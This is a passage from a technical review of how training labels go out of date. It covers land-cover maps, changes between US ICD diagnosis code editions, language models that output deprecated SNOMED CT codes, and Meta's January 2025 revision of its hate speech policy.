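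Much of this weak link comes from one map, GlobCover. It describes 2009, but it is also one of the coarsest maps, with cells 300 metres wide, so its poor scores may have little to do with its age. Without it, r for accuracy shrinks to −0.22, accounting for 5% of the variation, and r for F1 is close to zero. For recall, r is 0.30, meaning that older maps did slightly better. Accuracy is also a poor guide where cropland is rare. In Mali, where about 2% of the points are cropland, a map that showed none of them as cropland was about 97% accurate.

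The maps also disagree for reasons unrelated to age, such as how their makers define cropland. One map counts fallow fields, orchards and coffee plantations, while another leaves out woody crops. In every country, less than 0.5% of the land is marked as cropland by all 11 maps. Differences this large would make the effect of a few years of change hard to see.

Kerner and colleagues conclude that a map within a few years of the date of interest may be good enough for most studies. That is sensible advice for people who use the maps directly, but it does not show how much training on an old map harms a new classifier.

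### Common Ground

Pairing each label with an image from the same year avoids expired labels. A team can train a classifier on 2018 images with 2018 labels, then run it on images from 2023. The risk is that land that hasn't changed may look different in the new images because the season was drier or the camera was a different model. Singh and colleagues compared reusing a classifier this way with four other strategies, including their own, Common Ground.

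The study mapped three kinds of invasive tree (wattles, gums and pines) in the Western Cape of South Africa in 2018 and 2023, once with Sentinel-2 images and once with images from aircraft. It used fewer than 1,600 labelled points for this. It also mapped eight broad land-cover categories across much of Europe, at 33,734 LUCAS points in 2015 and 2018. For the tree points, the researchers checked every 2018 label by eye against recent high-resolution images. They assigned a new label where the land had changed, except at 41 points that they could not identify with confidence.

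The table gives F1 scores for the later year, averaged over the categories so that rare trees count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. All scores are for a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees.

| Strategy | What the classifier trains on | Trees, satellite | Trees, aircraft | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full relabelling | New images, with every point relabelled by hand | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
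| Simple reuse | Old images with old labels | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Sampling the old map | New images, with labels copied from the old map where the land looks unchanged | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Stable points | Old images with old labels, plus new images of the points that look unchanged | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Common Ground | The same, plus new images of the changed points with predicted labels | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

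The last two strategies depend on software that detects change. For the trees, Singh and colleagues used an algorithm that finds the combinations of colour bands that match most closely between the two images, then measures how much each pixel differs in those combinations. It repeats the calculation with less weight on the pixels that differ more, so the comparison is based increasingly on unchanged land. Pixels that still differ by more than a threshold count as changed. For Europe they used an existing dataset that tracks each pixel through many images and marks sudden breaks in its usual seasonal pattern.

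Suppose there are 1,500 points and the software marks 200 as changed. The first model trains on the old images of all 1,500 points and the new images of the 1,300 stable points, a total of 2,800 examples, all with their old labels. It then predicts a category for each of the 200 changed points from its new image. The final model trains on all 3,000 examples, including the 200 with predicted labels.

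Change detection software can mistake a change in appearance for a change in land cover. A ploughed field looks quite unlike the same field in June, and a drought can brown a whole hillside, but neither changes the category. Discarding these points wastes good labels but does little other harm. The software can also miss a real change, which leaves the old, now incorrect label on the new image.

Choosing stable points by software worked about as well as choosing them by hand. The F1 scores were 0.54 and 0.56 respectively for the satellite images, and 0.58 and 0.57 for the aircraft images. But the recommended settings worked badly for the tree maps, so Singh and colleagues had to set the threshold themselves, using places they knew had changed or stayed the same. This would be harder for a team without such examples.

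The reported improvement of Common Ground over simple reuse is 21–40% for the trees. These are percentage points, since they match differences in F1 score. The low end is the satellite result in the table, 0.64 against 0.43, which is a relative gain of nearly half. The high end comes from the aircraft images and a second classifier, a neural network called TabPFN, which scored 0.72 with Common Ground and 0.32 with simple reuse. Common Ground also beat full relabelling by 10–16 points. Better labels are unlikely to explain that, because full relabelling uses the checked labels, but Common Ground trains on images from both years and so has about twice as many examples.

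These gains are weak evidence about expired labels, because simple reuse pairs old labels with old images, and those labels are right for those images. Simple reuse does poorly mainly because the land's appearance changed. The aircraft flew with different sensors in 2018 and 2023, and at first simple reuse scored only 0.01 on their images. Rescaling the brightness of the images, without changing any labels, raised the random forest's score to the 0.36 in the table.

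One could measure the damage from expired labels by training two models on the same 2023 images, one with the unchanged 2018 labels and one with the checked 2023 labels, and scoring both on checked labels from other places. Singh and colleagues had the data for this comparison, but it isn't one of their five strategies.

In Europe, simple reuse did as well as full relabelling, and Common Ground gained only 2 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of scores across test regions (0.10 to 0.12). Singh and colleagues suggest that LUCAS surveyors could visit less often. This may be right for eight broad categories over three years, but earlier researchers had already removed mixed plots, ambiguous categories and points whose appearance didn't fit their label. Some of the removed points may have been places where the land cover was changing.

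### Three unchanged years

The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, which publishes yearly land-cover maps of the country, picks labels in a simpler way. It assumes that land changes gradually, as Bilson, McCrory and Pustogvar (2025) explain in *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models*. If the last three yearly maps all give a parcel of land the same category, and the parcel is at least 80% one kind of land, the centre uses that category as this year's label.

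Bilson and colleagues adapted the rule to single pixels 10 metres wide. To make labels for 2020, they compared the maps for 2017, 2018 and 2019, and for 2021 they compared those for 2018, 2019 and 2020. They also required the classifier that produced the maps to have given the category a probability above 95%.

The rule limits how much time a label has had to become outdated. If 0.5% of land changes category each year, about 1 in 200 accepted labels will be outdated by the year of use, compared with nearly 1 in 20 labels copied from a ten-year-old map. The rule can't detect a change during the year of use, such as construction on a field in spring 2020, or a mistake that appears in all three maps.

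In a 20 km square of Scotland, the filter used by Bilson and colleagues kept only 189,142 pixels, or 4.7%. Not all of the rejected pixels had changed. Many probably failed because the classifier was unsure of them or because its answer varied from year to year. No pixels in the "other land" category passed.

The remaining land is easy to classify, and Bilson and colleagues drew their test pixels from it too. They trained models on 2020 images and tested them on 2021 images, but kept only pixels with the same label in both years. Like simple reuse in Singh and colleagues' study, this tests how well a model handles a change in appearance.

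### Demolished and newly built roads and buildings

Before these studies, researchers had tried to repair old maps directly. Zorzi, Bittner and Fraundorfer (2020), in *Map-Repair*, trained a neural network that takes an aerial image and an existing map of building outlines. It shifts and rotates each outline to fit the image, removes outlines of buildings that no longer exist, and draws the missing ones. To make training examples, they took a good map, moved and rotated its outlines at random, deleted some, and inserted others where no building stood.

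They scored the result by intersection over union (IoU), the area marked as building in both the map and the truth, divided by the area marked as building in either. On 771 outlines in Bloomington from the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, IoU rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Moving the outlines into place alone raised it to 0.73, and adding and removing buildings raised it by another 0.06.

Bastani and Madden collected real corrections instead. Their dataset, MUNO21, covers 21 US cities. They compared successive yearly versions of OpenStreetMap from 2012 to 2019, picked out 514 places where volunteers had changed the roads, and used aerial photographs to work out why:

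| Reason for the correction | Places |
|---|---|
| Somebody had built a new road | 164 |
| Somebody had removed a road | 48 |
| The road was already there in 2012 but missing from the map | 259 |
| The map showed a road that was not there in 2012 | 100 |

The numbers add up to 571 because some places have more than one reason. The first two rows, which make up 37% of the total, are expired labels. Most of the rest look like label noise, but the photographs begin in 2012, so some of these labels may have expired before then. A road built in 2008 and added to the map in 2015 counts as missing, although the map may have been right until 2008. Bastani and Madden also left out unclear cases, so the proportions may not hold for street maps in general.

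Bastani and Madden tested five existing methods for updating maps from photographs. The best method left 95% of unchanged places alone while making about 30% of the needed improvement elsewhere. They estimate that even a 1% error rate would add more than 12,000 mistakes to the US map with each update.

Removing demolished roads worked worst, because the program also deleted intact roads nearby. The paper attributes this to the training examples, where the unchanged roads all came from places where nothing else had changed, so the model had never seen an intact road next to a demolished one.

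Bastani, He and colleagues (2021), in *Updating Street Maps using Changes Detected in Satellite Imagery*, got better results for new roads by accepting a road only if it showed up clearly in the new image and not in the old one. Footpaths, runways and tracks through fields look like roads from above, so a program that uses only the latest image keeps adding them to the map.

As a second check, the method uses another network trained to predict whether two pictures from different dates show the same spot. The method treats a wrong "no" as a sign of construction. At a setting where it found half of the new roads, its error rate was 3%, compared with 12% for earlier methods.

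The images from both dates were labelled with a single road map, so a road built between the two dates is mislabelled in the images from one date. This probably did little harm because new roads are so rare, and the second network doesn't use the road labels.

### Simulating errors in the labels

More recently, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how much bad labels harm image models in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*. They tested nine models, eight of them pretrained, on ten datasets. They spoiled good labels by shifting them, making them coarser, loosening their outlines or leaving objects out. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each kind of error until all four had the same IoU with the good labels. Shifted labels did the least damage on all nine datasets where they tested all four.

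Saif and colleagues say they did not simulate changes over time. Of the four errors in their benchmark, leaving objects out is the closest to such a change, since an old map lacks the newest houses. It was the most damaging of the four on SpaceNet 2, a set of building outlines. But an old map also shows houses that no longer exist, and the benchmark doesn't include extra objects or wrong categories.

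Saif and colleagues also trained models on a few real labels from existing maps. In one case, they replaced detailed labels for the area around Chesapeake Bay, with cells 1 metre wide, with far coarser ones from NLCD. This lowered the models' scores by 21.4 points, against 12.1 for simulated coarse labels. But the real labels matched the detailed ones less closely than the simulated labels did, and once they allowed for that, the gap between the two drops shrank to 0.2 points. If some of the NLCD labels had expired, they did no visible damage beyond what equally poor coarse labels would do.

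## When the category system changes: medical codes

Land-cover labels become outdated gradually, as individual fields and building sites change. When a new edition of a medical code book takes effect, labels across a whole country can become outdated on the same day, although no patient's health has changed. This happened in the United States on 1 October 2015, when hospitals, doctors and insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD).

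### How a diagnosis becomes a label

A diagnosis code is a short string that stands for a disease, an injury or another reason for seeing a doctor. The code for enlarged tonsils, for example, was 474.11 in the ninth revision and is J35.1 in the tenth. The doctor picks a diagnosis from a menu, or a trained coder chooses the code based on the doctor's note, and the clinic sends the code to the insurer with the bill.

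The World Health Organization (WHO) develops the ICD, and countries adapt it. The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), maintains the US version, whose suffix, CM, stands for "Clinical Modification". The US version is far more detailed than the original. Wu, Gifford and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, counted 94,201 codes in ICD-10-CM and 12,027 in the WHO's ICD-10.

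The non-profit SNOMED International maintains a separate list, SNOMED CT, for recording clinical details. ICD codes sum up a visit or hospital stay, while a SNOMED CT code can be attached to a single phrase in the notes, such as "foot drop".

Researchers like to use codes as labels because clinics have already assigned billions of them. Wu and colleagues explain the method with type 2 diabetes. They sort ICD codes into 1,866 broader groups called phecodes, and a patient with a code in the group "Type 2 diabetes" counts as a case. A patient in the comparison group must have no code in the diabetes family. That rules out people with type 1 diabetes and people with abnormal blood sugar, who may have undiagnosed diabetes.

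A label made this way depends on the code book, the table that groups codes into diseases, and the rule for choosing the comparison group. The scheme version includes all three, so a new edition of any of them can make the label wrong.

### October 2015

The United States had used the tenth revision for death certificates since 1999, but it twice delayed the change for living patients, which finally came in October 2015. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims for more than 18 million privately insured people and found that 99.8% of diagnoses that month used the new codes. The number of available codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486.

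A clean break makes it easy to tell which edition a label belongs to, since most new codes begin with a letter and most old ones don't. It also means that coders never routinely gave the same patient both codes. Ellis and colleagues point out that the official conversion tables date from before doctors started using the new codes, so nobody could check them in advance against real practice.

A team could avoid conversion by discarding the old labels and training only on new ones, but the earliest new labels have problems too. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) cites a consulting firm's analysis of more than 30,000 Maryland hospital records from the first nine months of ICD-10 use. On manual review, in 16% of cases the firm recommended coding changes that would have affected how severe the illness appeared or which payment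 group the case fell into. The review gives no matching figure for the old codes, so it's unclear how much of this was due to the switch.

Ellis and colleagues found that doctors and coders rarely used some of the more specific codes in 2015 and 2016, and began using them regularly only in 2017. Two labels from the same edition can therefore differ in detail because one coder had learned the new codes and the other had not.

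### Why a table cannot convert the old labels

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, provides conversion tables called the General Equivalence Mappings. One set lists the possible new codes for each old code, and another converts in the reverse direction. Each row has a five-digit flag. According to *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*, 00000 marks an exact one-to-one match and 10000 an approximate one.

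Real codes have the same problem as the broken forearm example. Surgeons used to record the keyhole removal of one ovary under the procedure code 65.31. The new list has separate codes for the right ovary and the left, so the table gives both. *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, the federal health department's guide to the tables, says there is "no basis for choosing a closest match".

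For The Record, a magazine about medical records, lists five types of mapping used by the researcher Boyd. They differ in what they allow someone to do with an old label:

| Type of mapping | Meaning | Converting an old label |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One old code corresponds to one new code | A table can do it |
| Class to subclass | One old code corresponds to several new ones, such as left and right | Someone must check the patient's record |
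| Subclass to class | Several old codes correspond to one new code | A table can do it, but detail is lost |
| Convoluted | Merged or modified codes have no clear correspondence | Someone must check the patient's record |
| No translation | No new code corresponds | The label has no place in the new list |

Convoluted mappings are common. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study in which Boyd's team examined 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois Medicaid, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, and found that 36% of the mappings were convoluted. The figure was 55% for procedure codes in the same 2010 data. Another study of Illinois Medicaid, *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, found that 25% of the codes used in internal medicine had convoluted mappings and that these codes accounted for 30% of the money paid out.

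Estimates of how many codes convert cleanly vary widely. Ellis and colleagues cite a figure of 5% for ICD-9-CM codes with a one-to-one match. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* gives counts of 10,741 old codes with a single match in the new list and 5,297 with several, so 67% of these have a single match.

The two figures probably measure different things. An old code can have a single match that is only approximate, or that it shares with other old codes. A script could convert about two-thirds of the old codes without choosing between matches, but few of the new codes would mean exactly what the old ones meant. A user who sees a complete column of new codes has no warning of this unless the script also keeps the flags.

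One way around the problem is to convert the codes from both editions into the same broader groups. Wu and colleagues tested this on 357,728 patients who had codes from both editions, comparing the 18 months before the switch with the 18 months after it. Of the 65,216 patients in the high blood pressure group before the switch, 76% were in it again afterwards. The figure was also 76% for type 2 diabetes, but 8% for intestinal infections, which most people recover from.

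High blood pressure seldom goes away, so 76% may look low. But Wu and colleagues read the records of 30 patients with chronic conditions who had dropped out of the group for their condition, and found none whom the conversion had missed. Some had few visits in the later period, and others had seen only a specialist, such as a neurologist who had no reason to record their blood pressure. Thirty records are too few to rule out occasional errors, but the test suggests that broad groups carry over fairly well.

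A model trained on such groups can learn to recognise diabetes, but not the finer distinctions that the new edition introduced. Some researchers instead train a single model on codes from several editions. Either way, the problem will return with ICD-11. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* reports 3,453 ICD-10-CM codes with several matches in ICD-11 and 927 with none.

### Sudden changes in recorded disease

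Kusnoor and colleagues also describe a study of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. When the new codes took effect, the recorded frequency of some diseases changed abruptly, with changes ranging from a fall of 8.9% for cardiac arrhythmias to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses.

Health rarely changes that fast, and there's no reason it should do so on the date of an administrative change. Ellis and colleagues provide a better argument. They sorted the same insurance claims with three grouping systems, then fitted a trend to each category's monthly rate, allowing for a sudden step in October 2015. With the WHO's 19 broad chapters, no category had a step of 20% or more. With the two finer systems, about 16% of categories did, and the two often gave different results for the same disease. Since all three systems used the same patients and bills,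 the differences must come from the grouping.

Death certificates provide the cleanest comparison because the same deaths can be ranked under different coding rules. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study of how the leading causes of 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, would rank under the tenth revision. Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out.

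#### Psychosis and the search box

The software doctors use to record diagnoses can also cause a change. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covers ten US health systems with more than 8 million members. Diagnosis rates for seven of eight mental health categories were about the same in the year before the switch to ICD-10-CM and the year after. The rate for the eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia and related disorders, fell from 48 to 33 per 100,000 members a month.

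To find out why, the researchers examined how the record software suggests codes for the phrases doctors type. At one site, 31 phrases had led to the old code for unspecified psychosis, including 11 that contained "confusion" and 5 that contained "dementia". After the switch, only 16 of the 31 led to the new code for unspecified psychosis. The phrases about confusion and dementia led to other codes, such as the one for disorientation, or to none.

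The fall was largest among people aged 65 and over, who are more likely to have such symptoms. Stewart and colleagues had earlier found that many of the old psychosis diagnoses, particularly in older patients, had no psychotic symptoms documented in the notes. Those diagnoses were label noise, and the switch may have made later labels more accurate. Stewart and colleagues didn't read patients' notes for this study, so they could not confirm that.

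Psychosis rose in the Medicare data and fell in these ten health systems. The patients differed, and the definitions of the category may have too, so a correction factor taken from one dataset could easily be wrong for another. *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016*, a study of US veterans, found similar rates before and after the switch for most conditions, although recorded rates of mental health and substance use disorders fell.

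The older, confused patients had left the psychosis category, so those who remained were probably younger on average and more likely to have psychotic symptoms. The usual corrections for label shift assume that patients with a given label look the same as before. A monitoring tool would identify the drop in psychosis as label shift because the label became rarer, but adjusting only for the lower rate would leave a classifier fitted to the old mixture of patients.

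### A heart attack category with a new definition

The largest jump that Ellis and colleagues highlight is in heart attacks. One of the grouping systems they use comes from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which uses it to move money between insurers according to how sick their members are. In October 2015, the number of people in its category for acute myocardial infarction (heart attack) rose by 131.5%. The number did not change meaningfully in another federal agency's system.

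The reason was that HHS started to count non-STEMI codes as heart attacks in 2015, as the rival system already did. A non-STEMI is a heart attack without the characteristic raised segment on an electrocardiogram. The HHS category kept its name, but a patient with a non-STEMI would have had the label "no heart attack" in September and "heart attack" in October.

Some of these patients probably came from a neighbouring HHS category, unstable angina and other acute heart disease, which shrank by 31.6%. The heart attack category grew by about 1.2 people per 10,000 members a month, and the neighbouring category fell by about 0.9.

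Ellis and colleagues ran the 2017 version of the software on all their data from 2010 onwards, and the jump was still there. This suggests that the software applied one definition to the old codes and another to the new ones. Anyone who records only "HHS software, 2017 version" beside a label will therefore miss the change in definition.

The old labels can probably be repaired, however. The rival system counted non-STEMI heart attacks before 2015, so the old codes must have identified at least some of them. A team can find these patients and relabel them if it kept the original codes and not just a yes-or-no label for heart attack.

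Diabetes shows that a similar jump can occur without a decision to redefine the disease. Under the old codes, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the HHS system would not necessarily treat the low blood sugar as a complication of diabetes. The new edition has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which HHS counts as a complication. Recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%, and diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%. An old label of "diabetes without complications" might now be wrong for a patient who was given both old codes.

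### The yearly update

Smaller revisions take effect every 1 October. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) reported 487 new, 38 revised and 28 deleted codes for October 2025. The October 2026 revision has 190 new, four revised and 30 deleted codes, according to *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from ACDIS, a professional association for clinical documentation staff.

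Other counts of the October 2026 edition give 238 new codes and 21 deleted ones. *FY 2027 ICD-10-CM Update* (2026), by the consulting firm KZA, explains that the 238 includes 48 headings that clinics can't use on a bill. It also counts codes that remain as headings but can no longer be billed separately from deletions, which is probably why its deletion count is lower.

Under CMS's *October 2026 (2027 File) Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2026), the new codes apply to visits and hospital discharges from 1 October. A patient admitted on 28 September and discharged on 2 October therefore gets a code from the new edition. There is no grace period, according to Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026). Insurers reject bills that use deleted codes, but a training dataset has no such check unless somebody builds one.

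Most of the deleted codes were split into more specific ones. Physicians Practice's *New ICD-10 codes for fiscal year 2027 are out* (2026) gives the example of dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens. Its code, I42.0, now divides into I42.00 for unspecified cases, I42.01 for familial or genetic ones and I42.09 for others. A table could convert every old I42.0 label to I42.00, but the new labels wouldn't show a classifier which patients have the inherited form.

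### Heel pain

The October 2026 edition also splits M72.2. CDC's *September 2025 Topic Packet* (2025), a set of proposed changes for public discussion, explains that the code covered two conditions. Plantar fasciitis, the most common cause of heel pain, is a strain of the band of tissue under the foot, and Ledderhose disease is a genetic condition in which painful lumps grow in that tissue. The code also didn't show which foot was affected. Two podiatrists asked for separate codes because the shared one made it hard to know how many people had Ledderhose disease.

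The new edition has six codes in its place:

| | Right foot | Left foot | Unspecified foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantar fasciitis | M67.A01 | M67.A02 | M67.A09 |
| Plantar fascial fibromatosis (Ledderhose disease) | M72.21 | M72.22 | M72.20 |

No table can show which of the six codes should replace an old M72.2 label. Using "unspecified foot" avoids guessing the side, but each disease has its own "unspecified foot" code, so the disease would still be a guess. If a patient has plantar fasciitis in both feet, two new labels should replace the old one, because CDC expects doctors to assign the left and right codes together.

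Guessing the more common disease would be right for most records but wrong for every case of the rarer one. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 old M72.2 records, of which 950 are plantar fasciitis and 50 are Ledderhose disease. A table that converts all of them to M67.A09 is correct for 95% of them. But a classifier trained on the converted labels would have no examples labeled as Ledderhose disease, and would learn to classify every case of it as plantar fasciitis.

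Only the doctor's notes can supply the missing details, and reading them takes far more work than applying a conversion table. Converting the new codes back to the old one is simple because all six map to M72.2. A team that needs a consistent label across both periods can use the old category if it doesn't need to tell the two diseases apart.

A simple check of old labels against the new list may miss this split. CDC's proposal keeps M72.2 as a heading with the same name, "Plantar fascial fibromatosis", but no longer lists plantar fasciitis under it. A program that accepts headings would pass an old M72.2 label, although most patients with that label probably now belong under a different code.

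The example also shows that the number of deleted codes is a poor estimate of the damage, because clinics use some codes thousands of times more often than others. Thirty deletions are less than 0.05% of the codes in the US list, but heel pain is a common complaint. A useful estimate would count the labels in a particular dataset that use an affected code.

### Prediction models across the switch

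A change of code book can also harm a model whose labels don't come from the codes. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) showed this in *AI Gone Astray* with models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They couldn't access two commercial prediction systems, so they built their own models from the information those systems are known to use.

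One set of features followed the system sold by Epic, a maker of hospital software, and included diagnoses recorded as ICD codes. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network and a simpler logistic regression model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested both on later patients. They then repeated the experiment without the features based on ICD codes. The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

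| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

When its inputs included medical codes, the neural network was almost useless by the last period, because it had learned from ICD-9 codes and could not use the ICD-10 codes that replaced them. Its performance fell much less when the codes were left out. Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch to ICD-10 was a major cause of the decline.

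That holds for the neural network but not for logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else must have caused its loss. A random split of patients from all years would have hidden the problem, because on that split the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them.

In this experiment the codes were inputs, and the labels came from test results and doctors' orders. The experiment shows how a new code book harmed models that rely on codes, but it does not measure the harm from training on expired labels. The models were also stand-ins for the commercial products, and Yang and colleagues did not retrain them, though a hospital might have.

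Updating the inputs takes work even when both code books belong to the same revision. *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* describes using an American model to find a rare heart disease in German patients. Of 946 German codes, 721 matched the American list exactly and another 119 matched on their first three characters. The researchers had to look up the remaining 106 by hand.

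#### Sepsis labels that moved without a new definition

Yang and colleagues also found a change in the sepsis labels. They used the Sepsis-3 definition, under which sepsis begins when an organ failure score rises by at least two points around the time doctors suspect an infection. The records don't include doctors' suspicions, so the researchers looked for orders of both antibiotics and laboratory samples instead.

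Between the first period and the last, the average onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Over the same years, doctors took fewer samples in the first 10 hours of a patient's stay, and screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. If a doctor takes a sample later, the computer may record a later onset, even if the infection followed the same course.

Yang and colleagues interviewed clinicians, who suggested that the hospital's mix of patients had changed after mergers and partnerships with other hospitals, so some patients may actually have developed sepsis later. The study can't separate this explanation from a change in doctors' habits. The written definition stayed the same throughout, so recording the scheme version would not reveal a change in how doctors' habits affected the labels.

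### Language models and deprecated codes

Language models learn codes from text that spans many editions. A clinical note, textbook or web page may give a code without its edition, and a model may repeat the code years after it was removed from the list. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with SNOMED CT.

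Born and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on a collection of 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of which formed the test set. The models had to find medical phrases and give the SNOMED CT code for each. Annotators had labelled the collection with the May 2023 edition of SNOMED CT, so the researchers first had to update the labels to the March 2025 US edition.

Without outside help, 3.6% to 4.7% of the models' codes were deprecated (listed as inactive in the March 2025 edition), counting each code once however often a model used it. The rate was similar across the three models and hardly changed when the researchers told the models which phrases to code. Amazon's Comprehend Medical, a commercial service for analysing medical text, had a rate of 3.5%.

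Deprecated codes are harder to spot than invented ones, which were far more common. Depending on the model and the task, between 19% and 54% of the distinct codes broke the format rules and could never have been valid. Almost all of these had the wrong last digit, which a simple program can calculate from the others, so it can reject them without a copy of the list. A deprecated code passes that test because it was once correct. Detecting it requires a copy of the current edition that marks which codes are inactive.

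Retrieval reduced the rate to about 0.6%. In this setup, the model finds the phrases, and a program searches a SNOMED CT database for the five entries with the closest names to each one. The model then picks an entry instead of producing a code from memory. With retrieval, GPT-5.2 never gave a code that was missing from the March 2025 edition, so its remaining deprecated codes probably came from inactive entries in the database. Removing those entries should bring the rate close to zero.

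But retrieval lowered Claude Opus 4.6's F1 score for finding and coding phrases from 61% to 23%, although it raised a separate measure, based on how much of the text had the right code, from 9% to 15%. Born and colleagues tried only one retrieval setup and did not tune it.

Born and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result. They work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used the company's software to relabel the test documents. Their system then had an F1 score of 90%, far above every other system. They acknowledge that the relabelling favours their product, so the accuracy comparison deserves little weight. The count of deprecated codes is more trustworthy because it depends on the published SNOMED CT list, not on the company's labels. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

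## When the rule changes: content moderation

A program can find some outdated medical codes by checking them against the current list. That check rarely helps with social media posts, because moderators often sort them into a few categories, such as "allowed" and "violation", whose names stay the same when the rules change.

### From a policy to a label

Moderators and annotators rarely work from the public policy alone. *Policy-as-Prompt*, from a team at Spotify, describes several layers of documents, from platform-wide rules to policies for particular products to detailed guidelines for annotators. Companies regularly update these documents to cover new kinds of posts and borderline cases. An edit to the annotators' guidelines can therefore change the correct label for a post even if the public policy stays the same.

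Moderation policies can also be long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports policies of about 3,000 words at Bluesky, 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta. A moderator who removes a post may be applying a single sentence of the policy, but the training dataset may hold only the post and the word "violation".

Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts labelled "violation". Moderators labelled 1,500 of them under a rule that the company now deletes, and 400 of those 1,500 also broke another rule. The deletion makes the other 1,100 labels wrong. If moderators recorded which rule each post broke, the company has to reread at most 1,500 posts to find the wrong labels. Otherwise it may have to reread all 10,000. *Policy-as-Prompt* notes that relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical, so training sets can end up with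 labels from several versions of the policy.

Tightening a rule usually creates more relabeling work than loosening one, because it can make "allowed" labels wrong rather than "violation" labels, and ordinary traffic contains far more allowed posts. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 27 of 1,000 randomly sampled Bluesky posts to be unsafe. If the rule became stricter, someone would have to search the other 973 for new violations.

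### Meta's revision of 7 January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compares the two texts using Open Terms Archive, which stores successive versions of online services' terms. Such archives can also help to date old labels. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that Meta dropped its restriction on calling gay people mentally ill. Fortune (2025) lists some of the bans Meta kept.

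| Kind of post | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Calls gay people mentally ill | Banned | Allowed |
| Describes women as household objects or property | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Compares a group of people to filth or disease | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Denies that a group of people exists | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Calls for excluding people from toilets or sports leagues because of their sex or gender | Banned | Ban deleted |
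| Denies the Holocaust, or shows blackface | Banned | Banned |

Schneider treats all the deleted bans as new permissions. That is probably right for most posts, but deleting an example from a policy doesn't always make that kind of post acceptable. A moderator might still remove a comparison to disease under a broader rule against insults. The written permissions, such as the one for claims of mental illness, are clearer evidence that old labels have become wrong.

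A moderator who removed a post calling gay people mentally ill on 6 January applied the policy correctly. Two days later, the correct label for the same post was "allowed", while a post denying the Holocaust still had to be removed. Both posts might be stored under "hate speech", so the category name wouldn't show which label had become wrong. Checking old labels against the new list of categories would reject both, because "hate speech" is no longer on it, and renaming the old category "hateful conduct" would let both through.

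Meta said it made the overhaul because its systems made too many mistakes and some of its rules were wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its work against large spam attacks. Schneider quotes the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the rules restricting topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse".

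If a moderator or a program misapplied the old policy, the result was label noise. If Meta came to dislike a rule that its moderators had applied properly, the label was right when assigned and became wrong on 7 January. Meta's estimate of one or two in ten covers only label noise, because it counts posts that may not have broken the rules in force at the time.

The digital rights group EFF argued that Meta had applied its new standard selectively, in particular by allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. According to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, said in April that the company had acted "hastily" and had not published any prior review of the effects on human rights. The free-speech group FIRE, which had earlier called for narrow, well-defined rules that platforms can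 enforce consistently, was more welcoming and said it was eager to see the results.

### What Meta has said about its classifiers

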